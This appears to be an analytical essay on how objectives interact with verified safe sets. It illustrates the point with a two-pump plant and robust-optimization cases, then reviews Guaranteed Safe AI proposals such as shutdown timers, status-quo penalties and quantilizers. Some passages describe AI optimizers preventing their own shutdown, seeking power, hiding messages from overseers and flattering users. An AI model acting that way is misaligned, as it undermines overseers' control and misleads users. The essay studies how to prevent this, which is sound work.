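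If the plant then runs at that stated limit, it exceeds the true limit unless all ten errors are negative, which happens in about 1 in 1,000 cases. The last column of the table shows what happens if the plant stays 1 unit (two standard deviations) below the stated limit.

| Plans to choose from | Average overstatement | Chance of breaking the true limit, no margin | Chance with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
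| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 99.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A margin that is adequate for one plan is therefore too small for the best of many. The effect is weaker when the plans' true limits also differ. If those limits have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average overstatement for the best of ten plans falls to 0.54, because a high stated limit then partly reflects a high true limit.

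The same thing can happen inside a single verified set. Wherever the verifier underestimates a risk, the set extends too far, and an optimizer whose objective keeps increasing will favor those places. An optimizer whose objective peaks at (3, 4) gains nothing from choosing a plan with a higher limit, so it doesn't select for this error. Sound limits also remove the problem, because if no stated limit exceeds the true one, the largest stated limit doesn't either.

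### A limit nobody wrote down

Suppose the second liquid damages a seal whenever y exceeds 3, but the specification omits this limit. The plan (3, 4) has slack on all four stated limits but violates y ≤ 3 by as much as (6, 4) does. The vertex (6, 0), where two stated limits are active, satisfies y ≤ 3.

Cutting the total flow to 3 would protect the seal, because y could not exceed 3. But it would also give up most of the production, and someone who doesn't know about the seal can't know that 3 is low enough.

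Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a truss, a frame of thin elastic bars, to be as stiff as possible under one given load. The best design used only 12 of the 81 points where bars could meet. Under a different load, 1 percent as large, its compliance (a measure of how much a structure gives) was 17 times as high as under the original load. The problem had not required the truss to resist other loads. After they added that requirement, the new design's compliance under the original load was only 0.24 percent higher than the first design's.

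### Slack when there are many variables

A plan near the edge of the region is fairly unusual with two flow rates, but almost every plan is near an edge when there are many variables. Shrinking an n-dimensional ball to 95 percent of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.95ⁿ, so the outer 5 percent of the radius contains a share 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the volume. That share is 9.8 percent in 2 dimensions, 40 percent in 10 and 99.4 percent in 100. In a problem with 100 variables, a choice near the boundary is therefore weak evidence that it is there because of the objective.

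Suppose a larger plant has 100 flows, each with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 10. If an operator sets every flow at random, each one is on average 2.5 away from its nearer limit, but the smallest distance to any of the 200 limits averages 0.05. A report that gives only this smallest distance would make almost any plan look alarming. The engineers need to know which limits are close and how uncertain each one is.

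The margin needed also differs between constraints. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) deals with experiments in which an operator varies a process's settings to find better ones. It calculates a margin for each constraint from how sensitive that constraint is to the settings. If the settings satisfy every constraint by its margin, all settings within a chosen distance are safe too.

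For a linear constraint, the margin is the chosen distance times the length of the constraint's normal. At our plant, allowing for any change of up to 0.5 requires a margin of 0.5 in x ≤ 6 but 0.71 in x + y ≤ 10. If the larger plant had a limit on the sum of its 100 flows, the same distance would require a margin of 5.

### A model that gets the plant wrong

Even a specification that lists every requirement can fail to protect the plant if the model mispredicts a plan's effects. Suppose the engineers require the tank to stay below a certain temperature, but their model leaves out a reaction between the two liquids that overheats the tank whenever xy exceeds 11. At (3, 4), xy is 12, so the interior plan is unsafe. Three of the region's four vertices, (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 10), are safe because at least one pump is off at each.

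*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic, Andrew Dickson, who makes this objection using the Perseverance mission to Mars. According to Dickson, the guarantee covered only whether the onboard software would run correctly, not whether the spacecraft would land. The post replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them. It also proposes a runtime monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when they differ.

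Slack can give such a monitor time to act. Suppose a valve that the model treats as reliable sticks, and the total flow rises by 0.2 per minute. If the monitor and backup need three minutes to stop the rise, the flow increases by 0.6. A plant running at 9.4 stays within its limit, while one running at 10 exceeds it almost immediately.

The post describes another design that builds this allowance into the safe set. The verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could return the system to safety from wherever the main controller takes it. Recovery is then possible even at the edge of the set, as long as the model of recovery is right.

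Running in one place can also hide an error in the model. An operator who always runs the plant at (0, 10) never mixes the liquids, so the plant's records agree with a model in which they don't react. If prices then change and the optimum jumps to (6, 4), the product xy rises from 0 to 24. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study this kind of problem in AI agents. In their framework, an agent can represent only certain models of the world, none correct. It adopts the one that best fits the data its own actions have produced, then chooses the best action under that model, which produces more data of the same kind. A harmful behavior can persist because it generates data that support the beliefs that justify it. One of their examples is a chatbot that flatters its users because it can't tell approval from accuracy.

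Xu and colleagues analyze the agent's own beliefs rather than a verifier's model. Their argument would also apply to a verified system if its engineers fitted the world model to data from the system's own operation. The engineers would then have a reason to collect data in states that the plant never reaches when pursuing its objective.

### How small errors break real linear programs

A linear program has an optimal vertex, so real linear programs can show how small data errors affect an optimum on the boundary. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems. They solved each program with standard software, changed some coefficients slightly at random, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints. They changed only coefficients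 such as 15.79081, which look like measurements or forecasts. They kept equality constraints fixed, along with simple coefficients such as 1 or 3/4, which probably reflect a problem's structure.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that with errors of 0.01 percent, 13 of the 90 solutions broke at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its limit. Six of the 13 broke one by more than 100 percent. The largest violation, in a program called PILOT4, was 210,000 percent.

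PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint, which is active at the optimum, requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.4. Ben-Tal and colleagues tested this constraint with larger errors of 0.1 percent. In 1,000 random trials, the solution violated it half the time, and in 18 percent of trials the violation was more than 150 percent of the limit. The worst possible combination of errors produces a violation of about 450 percent of the limit.

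These numbers follow from the printed solution, in which the negative terms of the sum add up to about −104,935 and the single positive term is about 104,958, which leaves 23.4. The positive term's coefficient is exactly 1, so only the negative terms are uncertain. An error of 0.1 percent in all of them comes to about 105, or 4.5 times the limit of 23.4. Like the plan at 10, the constraint has no slack, so any error in the wrong direction breaks it, which happens in half the trials. By the same arithmetic, errors of 0.01 percent could break this constraint by at most 45 percent of its limit, so the 210,000 percent figure must come from another constraint in PILOT4.

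These percentages can mislead because they measure the violation relative to the limit. A shortfall of 105 is large next to 23.4 but small next to the two totals of about 105,000, and how much it matters depends on what the constraint protects. Large violations also weren't typical, since no constraint failed by more than 50 percent in 77 of the 90 programs. The programs that did fail badly could be fixed with little loss, because solutions designed to withstand errors of 0.1 percent worsened the objective by less than 1 percent in every program.

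Errors in carrying out a plan have the same effect as errors in the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings by choosing how much to amplify each one. They sought to make the strongest signal in unwanted directions as weak as possible while keeping the signal in the desired directions between 0.9 and 1. With exact amplifications, the best design reduced the strongest unwanted signal to 0.018. When they changed each amplification at random by up to 0.1 percent, the strongest unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536 in a sample of 100 trials, and the signal in the desired directions missed its limits by as much as 1,338. A design that allowed for errors had an unwanted signal of 0.065 with exact amplifications and at most 0.066 in the same test.

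An optimum with no active constraint can also be fragile. Near an interior optimum the loss grows only with the square of the error, but it can still be large if the objective curves sharply enough. In a second version of the antenna problem, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski put no limits on the signal and minimized the average deviation from an ideal pattern. The best design deviated by 0.014 without errors and by 0.17 to 0.89 with errors of up to 0.1 percent. A design that allowed for errors deviated by about 0.025, whether the errors were zero, 0.1 percent or 2 percent.

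### How real plants run at their limits

Operators often deliberately run chemical and gas plants at their limits. Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti observe in *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection* that a plant's best operating point is often where several active constraints meet. Skogestad (2026) says in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* that keeping a plant at its active constraints is usually the most important part of running it economically.

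One of his examples is a gas well whose pressure must not fall below 170 bar, because lower pressure may damage the reservoir. An operator who wants maximum production can set the requested valve opening to infinity. A controller overrides the request when the pressure gets too low, so the limits determine the flow. Another controller reduces the flow if the compressor reaches full speed and pressure builds up downstream.

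The active constraints can change with conditions. In Skogestad's other example, a fan ventilates a barn full of cows and normally runs at half speed, with no constraint active. On a cold day it has to slow down to keep the barn above 5 degrees, and when there are too many cows it has to speed up to keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. On a very cold day the fan can't meet both requirements, so the feasible set is empty and the controller gives priority to the carbon dioxide limit.

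Because flows and pressures fluctuate, a plant whose target is exactly at a limit will keep crossing it. Engineers therefore set the target slightly inside the limit and call the gap the back-off. Skogestad (2023) calculates the resulting loss in the objective as the constraint's multiplier times the back-off.

Suppose the total flow at our plant varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the engineers want a margin of three standard deviations, they aim for 9.4, and with a multiplier of 2 the back-off worsens the objective by 1.2. If better control halves the variation, they can aim for 9.7 and halve that loss. Under this "squeeze and shift" rule, engineers first reduce the variation and then move the target closer to the limit. For a soft constraint, where only the long-run average matters, Skogestad says no back-off is needed.

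*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which a small violation is expensive. A factory continuously produces antibodies for use as a drug, and at least 35 percent of them must have a certain sugar structure. The most profitable share is exactly 35 percent, but the factory must reject any product that falls below it. Since disturbances and model errors make some violations inevitable, the paper advises keeping a margin above the limit.

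Better control can't remove uncertainty about where the limit is. If the plant's total-flow limit is uncertain by 0.5, as before, and the flow varies by 0.2, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54, and a back-off of three standard deviations is 1.62. Halving the variation in flow reduces the back-off only to 1.53. To reduce it much further, the engineers have to learn more about the limit.

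*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses back-offs to cover several errors at once, including errors in the controller's limits and in its model of the plant. It sets their size with a validation procedure that gives probabilistic bounds on how well the plant will respect its limits. To conclude from trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a plan breaks a limit less than once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 3,000 independent runs without a violation. For once in a billion runs, they need about 3 billion. A factory that repeats the same process can build up a long record, but an AI system that proposes a new plan each time has no such record for any of its plans.

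## What objective should an optimizer confined to a verified safe set be given?

Suppose the engineers have verified total flows up to 10, but the tank can take only 9. Nobody at the plant knows this, so the optimizer still searches the same region. Whether the plant exceeds the true limit then depends on the objective.

| Objective | Where the plant runs | Total flow | Over the true limit by | 3x + 2y |
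|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | (6, 4) | 10 | 1 | 26 |
| 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y) | (5, 5) | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| the same, minus 0.01(x + y) | (4.6, 4.6) | 9.2 | 0.2 | 23 |
| the same, minus 0.05(x + y) | (3.0, 3.0) | 6 | – | 15 |
| −(x − 3)² − (y − 4)² | (3, 4) | 7 | – | 17 |
| min(x, 3) + min(y, 4), least flow among ties | (3, 4) | 7 | – | 17 |
| the same, most flow among ties | side from (6, 4) to (3, 7) | 10 | 1 | 23 to 26 |
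| the same, random point among ties | anywhere in the triangle | 7 to 10 | up to 1 | 22 on average |

The saturating objective's optimum exceeds the true limit by as much as the linear objective's does. Adding a cost of 0.01 per unit of flow moves the optimum into the interior, but its slack of 0.8 is smaller than the error of 1, so the plant is still unsafe. With the capped objective, safety depends on how ties are broken, and a random draw from the triangle of tied optima exceeds 9 with probability 5/9.

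Running at (3, 4) gives 17 on the linear measure instead of 26. That loss matters only if the designer wants what 3x + 2y measures, and in that case adding a margin to a limit loses less. For example, an optimizer told to keep the total flow at or below 9 would run at (6, 3) and score 24. But to choose that margin, someone would have to suspect the total-flow limit in particular and know roughly how far off it might be. Running at (3, 4) leaves a slack of at least 3 on every limit, which allows for an error of up to 3 in any of them.

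### Dalrymple's bounded tasks

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes more specific suggestions about the objective in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). He wants to give powerful AI systems only bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. He calls a task bounded if searching for a plan that maximizes the score is tractable, and he lists several conditions that the score should meet.

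The objective should have a floor and a ceiling, or simply be pass or fail. Without a ceiling, a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring a trillion is worth 1,000 on average, which beats a guaranteed 26. Bounds remove such gambles, but they don't move the optimum into the interior, since the logistic of 3x + 2y still peaks at (6, 4), on the boundary. If the plant passes whenever 3x + 2y is at least 17, about 43 percent of the verified region ties for best, including (3, 4) and (6, 4).

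Dalrymple also wants the score to depend on whole trajectories, including the actions taken, because otherwise "the ends may always justify the means". Suppose the plant owes a customer 100 drums on Friday. If the score counts only the drums in the warehouse that evening, filling 20 a day for five days scores the same as filling all 100 on Friday in a dangerous rush. A score that subtracts (v − 20)² for each day's output v gives the steady plan 0 and the rush −8,000. The optimum is then an interior peak, provided the plant can fill more than 20 drums a day.

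The next condition, which Dalrymple suggests, is to count the probability of success only up to a cap, such as 98 percent. Without a cap, an optimizer that maximizes this probability can nearly always find another safeguard to add, and he worries that gaining power is a way to raise the probability further. Suppose a plan succeeds 90 percent of the time and each safeguard cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. One safeguard gives 99 percent, which is above the cap, so adding more neither raises nor lowers the score. One safeguard therefore ties with ten unless the designer adds a tie-break. If no plan can exceed 95 percent, the cap has no effect.

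A cap of 98 percent suits the success of a task better than the avoidance of a catastrophe, because it would leave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. In a later discussion, Dalrymple gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. For a one-year plan, that threshold allows a chance of about 0.1 percent, one-twentieth of what the cap would leave.

### Staying close to the status quo

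Even a capped score may be easiest to reach by taking control of things that have nothing to do with the task. Dalrymple would therefore subtract a penalty for divergence from the status quo, meaning the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted. Suppose the plant now runs at (2, 3) and the objective is

3x + 2y − λ[(x − 2)² + (y − 3)²].

Its peak is at x = 2 + 1.5/λ and y = 3 + 1/λ. With λ = 1, the plant moves to (3.5, 4), where the total flow is 7.5. With λ = 0.6, the optimum is still inside the verified region, but the total flow is about 9.2, which exceeds the true limit. With λ = 0.5, the optimum reaches the edge of the region at (5, 5).

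Dalrymple points out a problem with the penalty. If the optimizer has a forecast of how the world would have gone, it can lower the penalty by forcing irrelevant things to follow the forecast, much as an optimizer with a target for output gains by suppressing variation. He proposes using Knightian uncertainty, which can't be expressed as a single probability. The world model would contain a set of possible human behaviors, and the optimizer would judge each plan by the largest divergence any of them could produce. He argues that the best way to keep this maximum low is to leave people alone.

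Suppose the staff choose to work h hours, where h could be anything from 0 to 10. If the plan doesn't affect them, h is the same with and without the AI system, so the divergence is 0 whatever h turns out to be. If the plan gives them orders, their response could differ from what they would have done by as much as 10, so leaving them alone is better. But if the designer defines the status quo as a fixed forecast of 5 hours, leaving the staff alone can produce a divergence of 5, while compelling them to work exactly 5 hours produces none. The remedy therefore works only if the comparison holds the unknown behavior fixed with and without the system.

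Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how Dalrymple would define divergence. The penalty has to allow the butterfly effects that any useful plan has on the people around it, but still rule out propaganda. Another commenter replied that the scheme already assumed worldwide agreement to follow the plans, so propaganda might be unnecessary, but conceded that this did not directly answer the question. If every useful plan could greatly change human behavior in the worst case, the maximum divergence would be large for all of them, and the penalty would do little to separate good plans from bad ones.

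### A deadline

Dalrymple's last condition is a shutdown timer. The score excludes everything that happens after a set time, so the optimizer gains nothing by preventing its own shutdown, and power that takes a long time to become useful is worth less to it. Suppose a spare pump costs 10 and earns 1 a day. With a deadline in 30 days, each pump adds 20 to the score, so the optimum is at the upper limit, buying as many as the rules allow. With a deadline in 5 days, each pump loses 5, so the optimum moves to the lower limit, buying none.

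A deadline also means that anything left over at the end adds nothing to the score. If the plant has 40 spare seals, and running the pumps harder wears out seals but earns slightly more, the optimal plan uses all 40 by the last day.

Joe Collman raised the general problem in an Alignment Forum exchange included in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* (davidad is Dalrymple's username). He asked whether a time-bounded objective gives up any assurance that outcomes after the deadline will be acceptable. The score alone gives no such assurance. A safety specification could provide some by setting conditions for the handover, such as a minimum stock of seals, but only if the designers think of them. Dalrymple's list relies on a similar condition, because the timer lets people change course only if the specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact.

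### Doing nothing, or doing too much

Collman also expected a sufficiently cautious system to be paralyzed. If it must be safe under many candidate specifications, its feasible set is the overlap of the sets they allow, which may contain little besides inaction. The overlap could even be empty, for example if one candidate limits the plant's total flow to 2 and another requires at least 3 to keep a pipe from freezing.

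Dalrymple agreed that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing. He considers this tolerable and thinks some ambitious tasks can avoid it. His example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He concedes that such tasks would not be enough to end the period in which someone could cause a catastrophe with AI.

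Collman's other worry was that the system would lock the world into whichever path its specification rates as least harmful. Dalrymple's answer is to have the penalty compare outcomes with the part of the status quo in which the goal happens to be met, rather than with the whole status quo. Suppose the plant, left alone, meets its orders on 20 percent of days. On those days the weather, the traffic and the staff's lunch hour still vary. A plan that meets the orders every day and leaves everything else to vary as it does on those days has no penalty. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a plan that also fixes the outcome of an unrelated coin flip has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that fixes ten independent flips has a penalty of 6.9, so locking in the whole future would carry a very large penalty.

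Collman called this a two-edged sword because the specification leaves out some facts that people want to be highly likely. Suppose a small spill occurs on half of the days when the plant meets its orders. Preventing the spill adds 0.69 to the plan's penalty, exactly as much as fixing the coin flip. The designer can avoid this by adding "no spill" to the goal, but only after thinking of it. The objection seems to hold for any penalty that measures how much a plan changes things but not whether the changes are good. Dalrymple proposes penalizing complicated plans to leave no room for hidden messages. Collman makes the same point about this penalty, which may also remove helpful behavior.

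### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple developed these ideas further as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research because each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its help.

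Dalrymple is now a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has also dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, though first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modeling and verification, which it will apply first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity funding as still open, and the programme ends in late 2027. It has therefore moved away from the applications most like the plant, where someone could have tested Dalrymple's conditions on a physical process.

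The new thesis keeps the comparison with the status quo, but as a constraint instead of a penalty. One kind of specification that Ammann describes sets an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. If more risk always increases output, the optimal plan takes all the extra risk that the bound allows.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says that he no longer expects companies and governments to coordinate on such a scheme, though he still considers it technically possible. He now describes it in terms of problems with exactly one best answer. For example, an AI system in a sealed environment might have to design a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. The specification would add enough ranked tie-breakers, perhaps 50, for the system to prove that only one design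 is best. These might include the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. An untrustworthy system could then give that design or withhold it, but it could not hide a message in the details. He estimates that tasks for which people could write such a specification account for between 5 and 12 percent of GDP.

At the plant, a single tie-breaker is enough to pick one point from the capped objective's triangle, but "highest 3x + 2y" would pick (6, 4), which exceeds the true limit of 9. The linear objective has a unique optimum without any tie-breaker, and that optimum is unsafe. Uniqueness removes the system's discretion, but it doesn't correct an error in the model's limits, which carries over into the proof.

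### Aiming for a value instead of the maximum

Some researchers would give up maximization. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig and hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are desired ranges, which the project calls aspirations. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, an aspiration has an upper limit as well as a lower one. A system managing the climate, for instance, might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

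The simplest algorithm of this kind makes the expected total equal a chosen number. It needs a world model, from which it calculates the highest and lowest expected totals still attainable from each state and after each action. It then works forward:

1. Choose an action after which the target is still attainable. If there is none, randomize between an action that leads to too much and one that leads to too little, so that the average is right.
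2. Observe what happens, and work out what the remaining steps must now contribute.
3. Repeat until the end.

Suppose a pump earns 10 on a fast day and 6 on a slow one, and the target for two days is 15. A fast first day would lead to a total of 16 or 20, both above the target, so the agent runs the pump slowly first. It then needs 9 from the second day, which it gets on average by running the pump fast with probability 3/4. If the model is correct, the algorithm reaches, on average, any target between the lowest and highest attainable totals.

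A maximizer usually has one best policy, whereas an aspiration leaves a large set of acceptable ones, from which the agent can choose a safer policy. At the plant, the aspiration 3x + 2y = 17 permits a line of points. The agent could choose (3, 4), which maximizes the smallest slack, or (5.67, 0), which minimizes total flow and leaves the second pump off.

The main weakness is that the aspiration doesn't determine which acceptable policy to choose. An agent that runs the plant at (6, 4) with probability 17/26 and shuts it down otherwise also averages 17, but it breaks the true limit about 65 percent of the time. Similarly, a system managing the climate to a target average temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Safety therefore has to come from the criterion that selects among the acceptable policies. If the agent optimizes that criterion, it is also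 an objective, and its optimum may lie on a boundary, as it does for "least total flow".

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative, the quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using the example of a stock-trading maximizer whose objective doesn't penalize causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those human traders would take. It ranks them by the objective and chooses at random from the top fraction q.

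Choosing only from the top fraction q of actions limits how far a quantilizer can depart from what people would do. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and every other action gets probability zero. An event with probability p under the trusted distribution therefore has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. Likewise, the average of any harm that is never negative grows by at most a factor of 1/q. If the plant's human operators exceed a total flow of 9 on 1 percent of days, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 based on their behavior exceeds it on at most 10 percent.

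The result depends on the trusted distribution. For example, engineers who have no records of human choices might instead use points drawn uniformly from the verified region.

| Top fraction q | Chance of exceeding 9 | Average 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 23.3 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 25.1 |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is nearly as unsafe as the maximizer it replaces. It still leaves some slack in the verified limit, but always less than 0.65.

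The bound also weakens with repeated choices. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.1 can make a particular five-day sequence 100,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Choosing a whole five-day plan at once would keep the factor at 10, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Even a factor of 10 gives little protection if the trusted distribution contains a rare action whose harm is enormous. Forethought, a research organization, also notes in a discussion of risk-averse AI systems that how to train a quantilizer remains an open problem.

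A simpler way to avoid the maximum is to stop optimizing early. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. They say that a trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, because its form is limited, its data are finite and its training is incomplete, and that the objective doesn't exactly match the developer's intent. Under strong optimization, these gaps can make results worse by the developer's standard, and nobody can tell in advance when that will start.

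The interior-point run for 3x + 2y has the same difficulty. Its total flow is about 7.5 at μ = 10, which is safe, and about 9.55 at μ = 1, which isn't. The total passes the true limit of 9 somewhere between them, but nothing in the calculation shows where. Someone who doesn't know the limit can stop early, but can't know whether they stopped early enough. Maier and colleagues draw a strong conclusion about loss of control from this, but that conclusion also depends on assumptions about how AI agents acquire power. Their narrower point, that the right stopping place is unknown, doesn't depend on those assumptions.

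### Checks on a proposed objective

Whatever form the objective takes, its designer can check several things before giving it to an optimizer.

**The engineers should inspect both the multipliers and the slacks.** If a limit has a positive multiplier, they should ask how well they know that limit and whether a margin is worth the resulting loss in the objective. Zero multipliers don't guarantee safety: in the table at the start of this section, the saturating objective with a cost of 0.01 has zero multipliers, yet its optimum exceeds the true limit. The engineers therefore also need to compare the slack with the likely error.

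**The objective should penalize use of every variable that the optimizer can otherwise use freely, including those it doesn't yet mention.** When the plant maximized x alone and could draw up to 5 units of river water, each unit of water allowed one more unit of x, so the optimum used all 5. A constant penalty per unit of water has to exceed 1 to change this. At 0.99 the plant still takes all 5 units, and at 1.01 it takes none. A penalty per unit that rises with use gives a more gradual result. If the objective subtracts w²/4 for w units of water, the optimum is w = 2. The penalties should reflect what the resource is worth to whoever else depends on it. As the content feed showed, penalizing the wrong resource can drive down the things the objective doesn't mention.

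If more than one plan achieves the highest value of the objective, the designer should state a tie-break. To check, the designer can find that value, hold the objective there, and find the smallest and largest possible total flow. For 3x + 2y, both are 10. For the capped objective they are 7 and 10, and for the pass mark of 17 they are 5.67 and 10. A wide range means that the objective leaves the decision to the solver. The designer should repeat this check for every quantity that matters, since plans with the same total flow can differ in other ways.

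Engineers should recompute the target when the verified set changes. If new evidence leads them to lower the verified limit on the total from 10 to 6, the quadratic optimum moves from (3, 4) to (2.5, 3.5), which is on the new edge, and its slack of 3 is gone. If the true limit is again 1 below the verified one, the plant exceeds it by 1, as it would under the linear objective. Moving the target to (2, 3) would restore a slack of 1.

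The aspiration 3x + 2y = 17 remains feasible after the same change, but the point that maximizes the smallest slack is now (5.5, 0.25), where that slack is only 0.25. Checking only that the goal is still attainable would miss how small the slack has become. Loosening a limit also calls for a recheck. If the engineers raise the verified total from 10 to 12, the quadratic optimum stays at (3, 4), but the linear one moves to (6, 6), on a limit that the plant has never tested.
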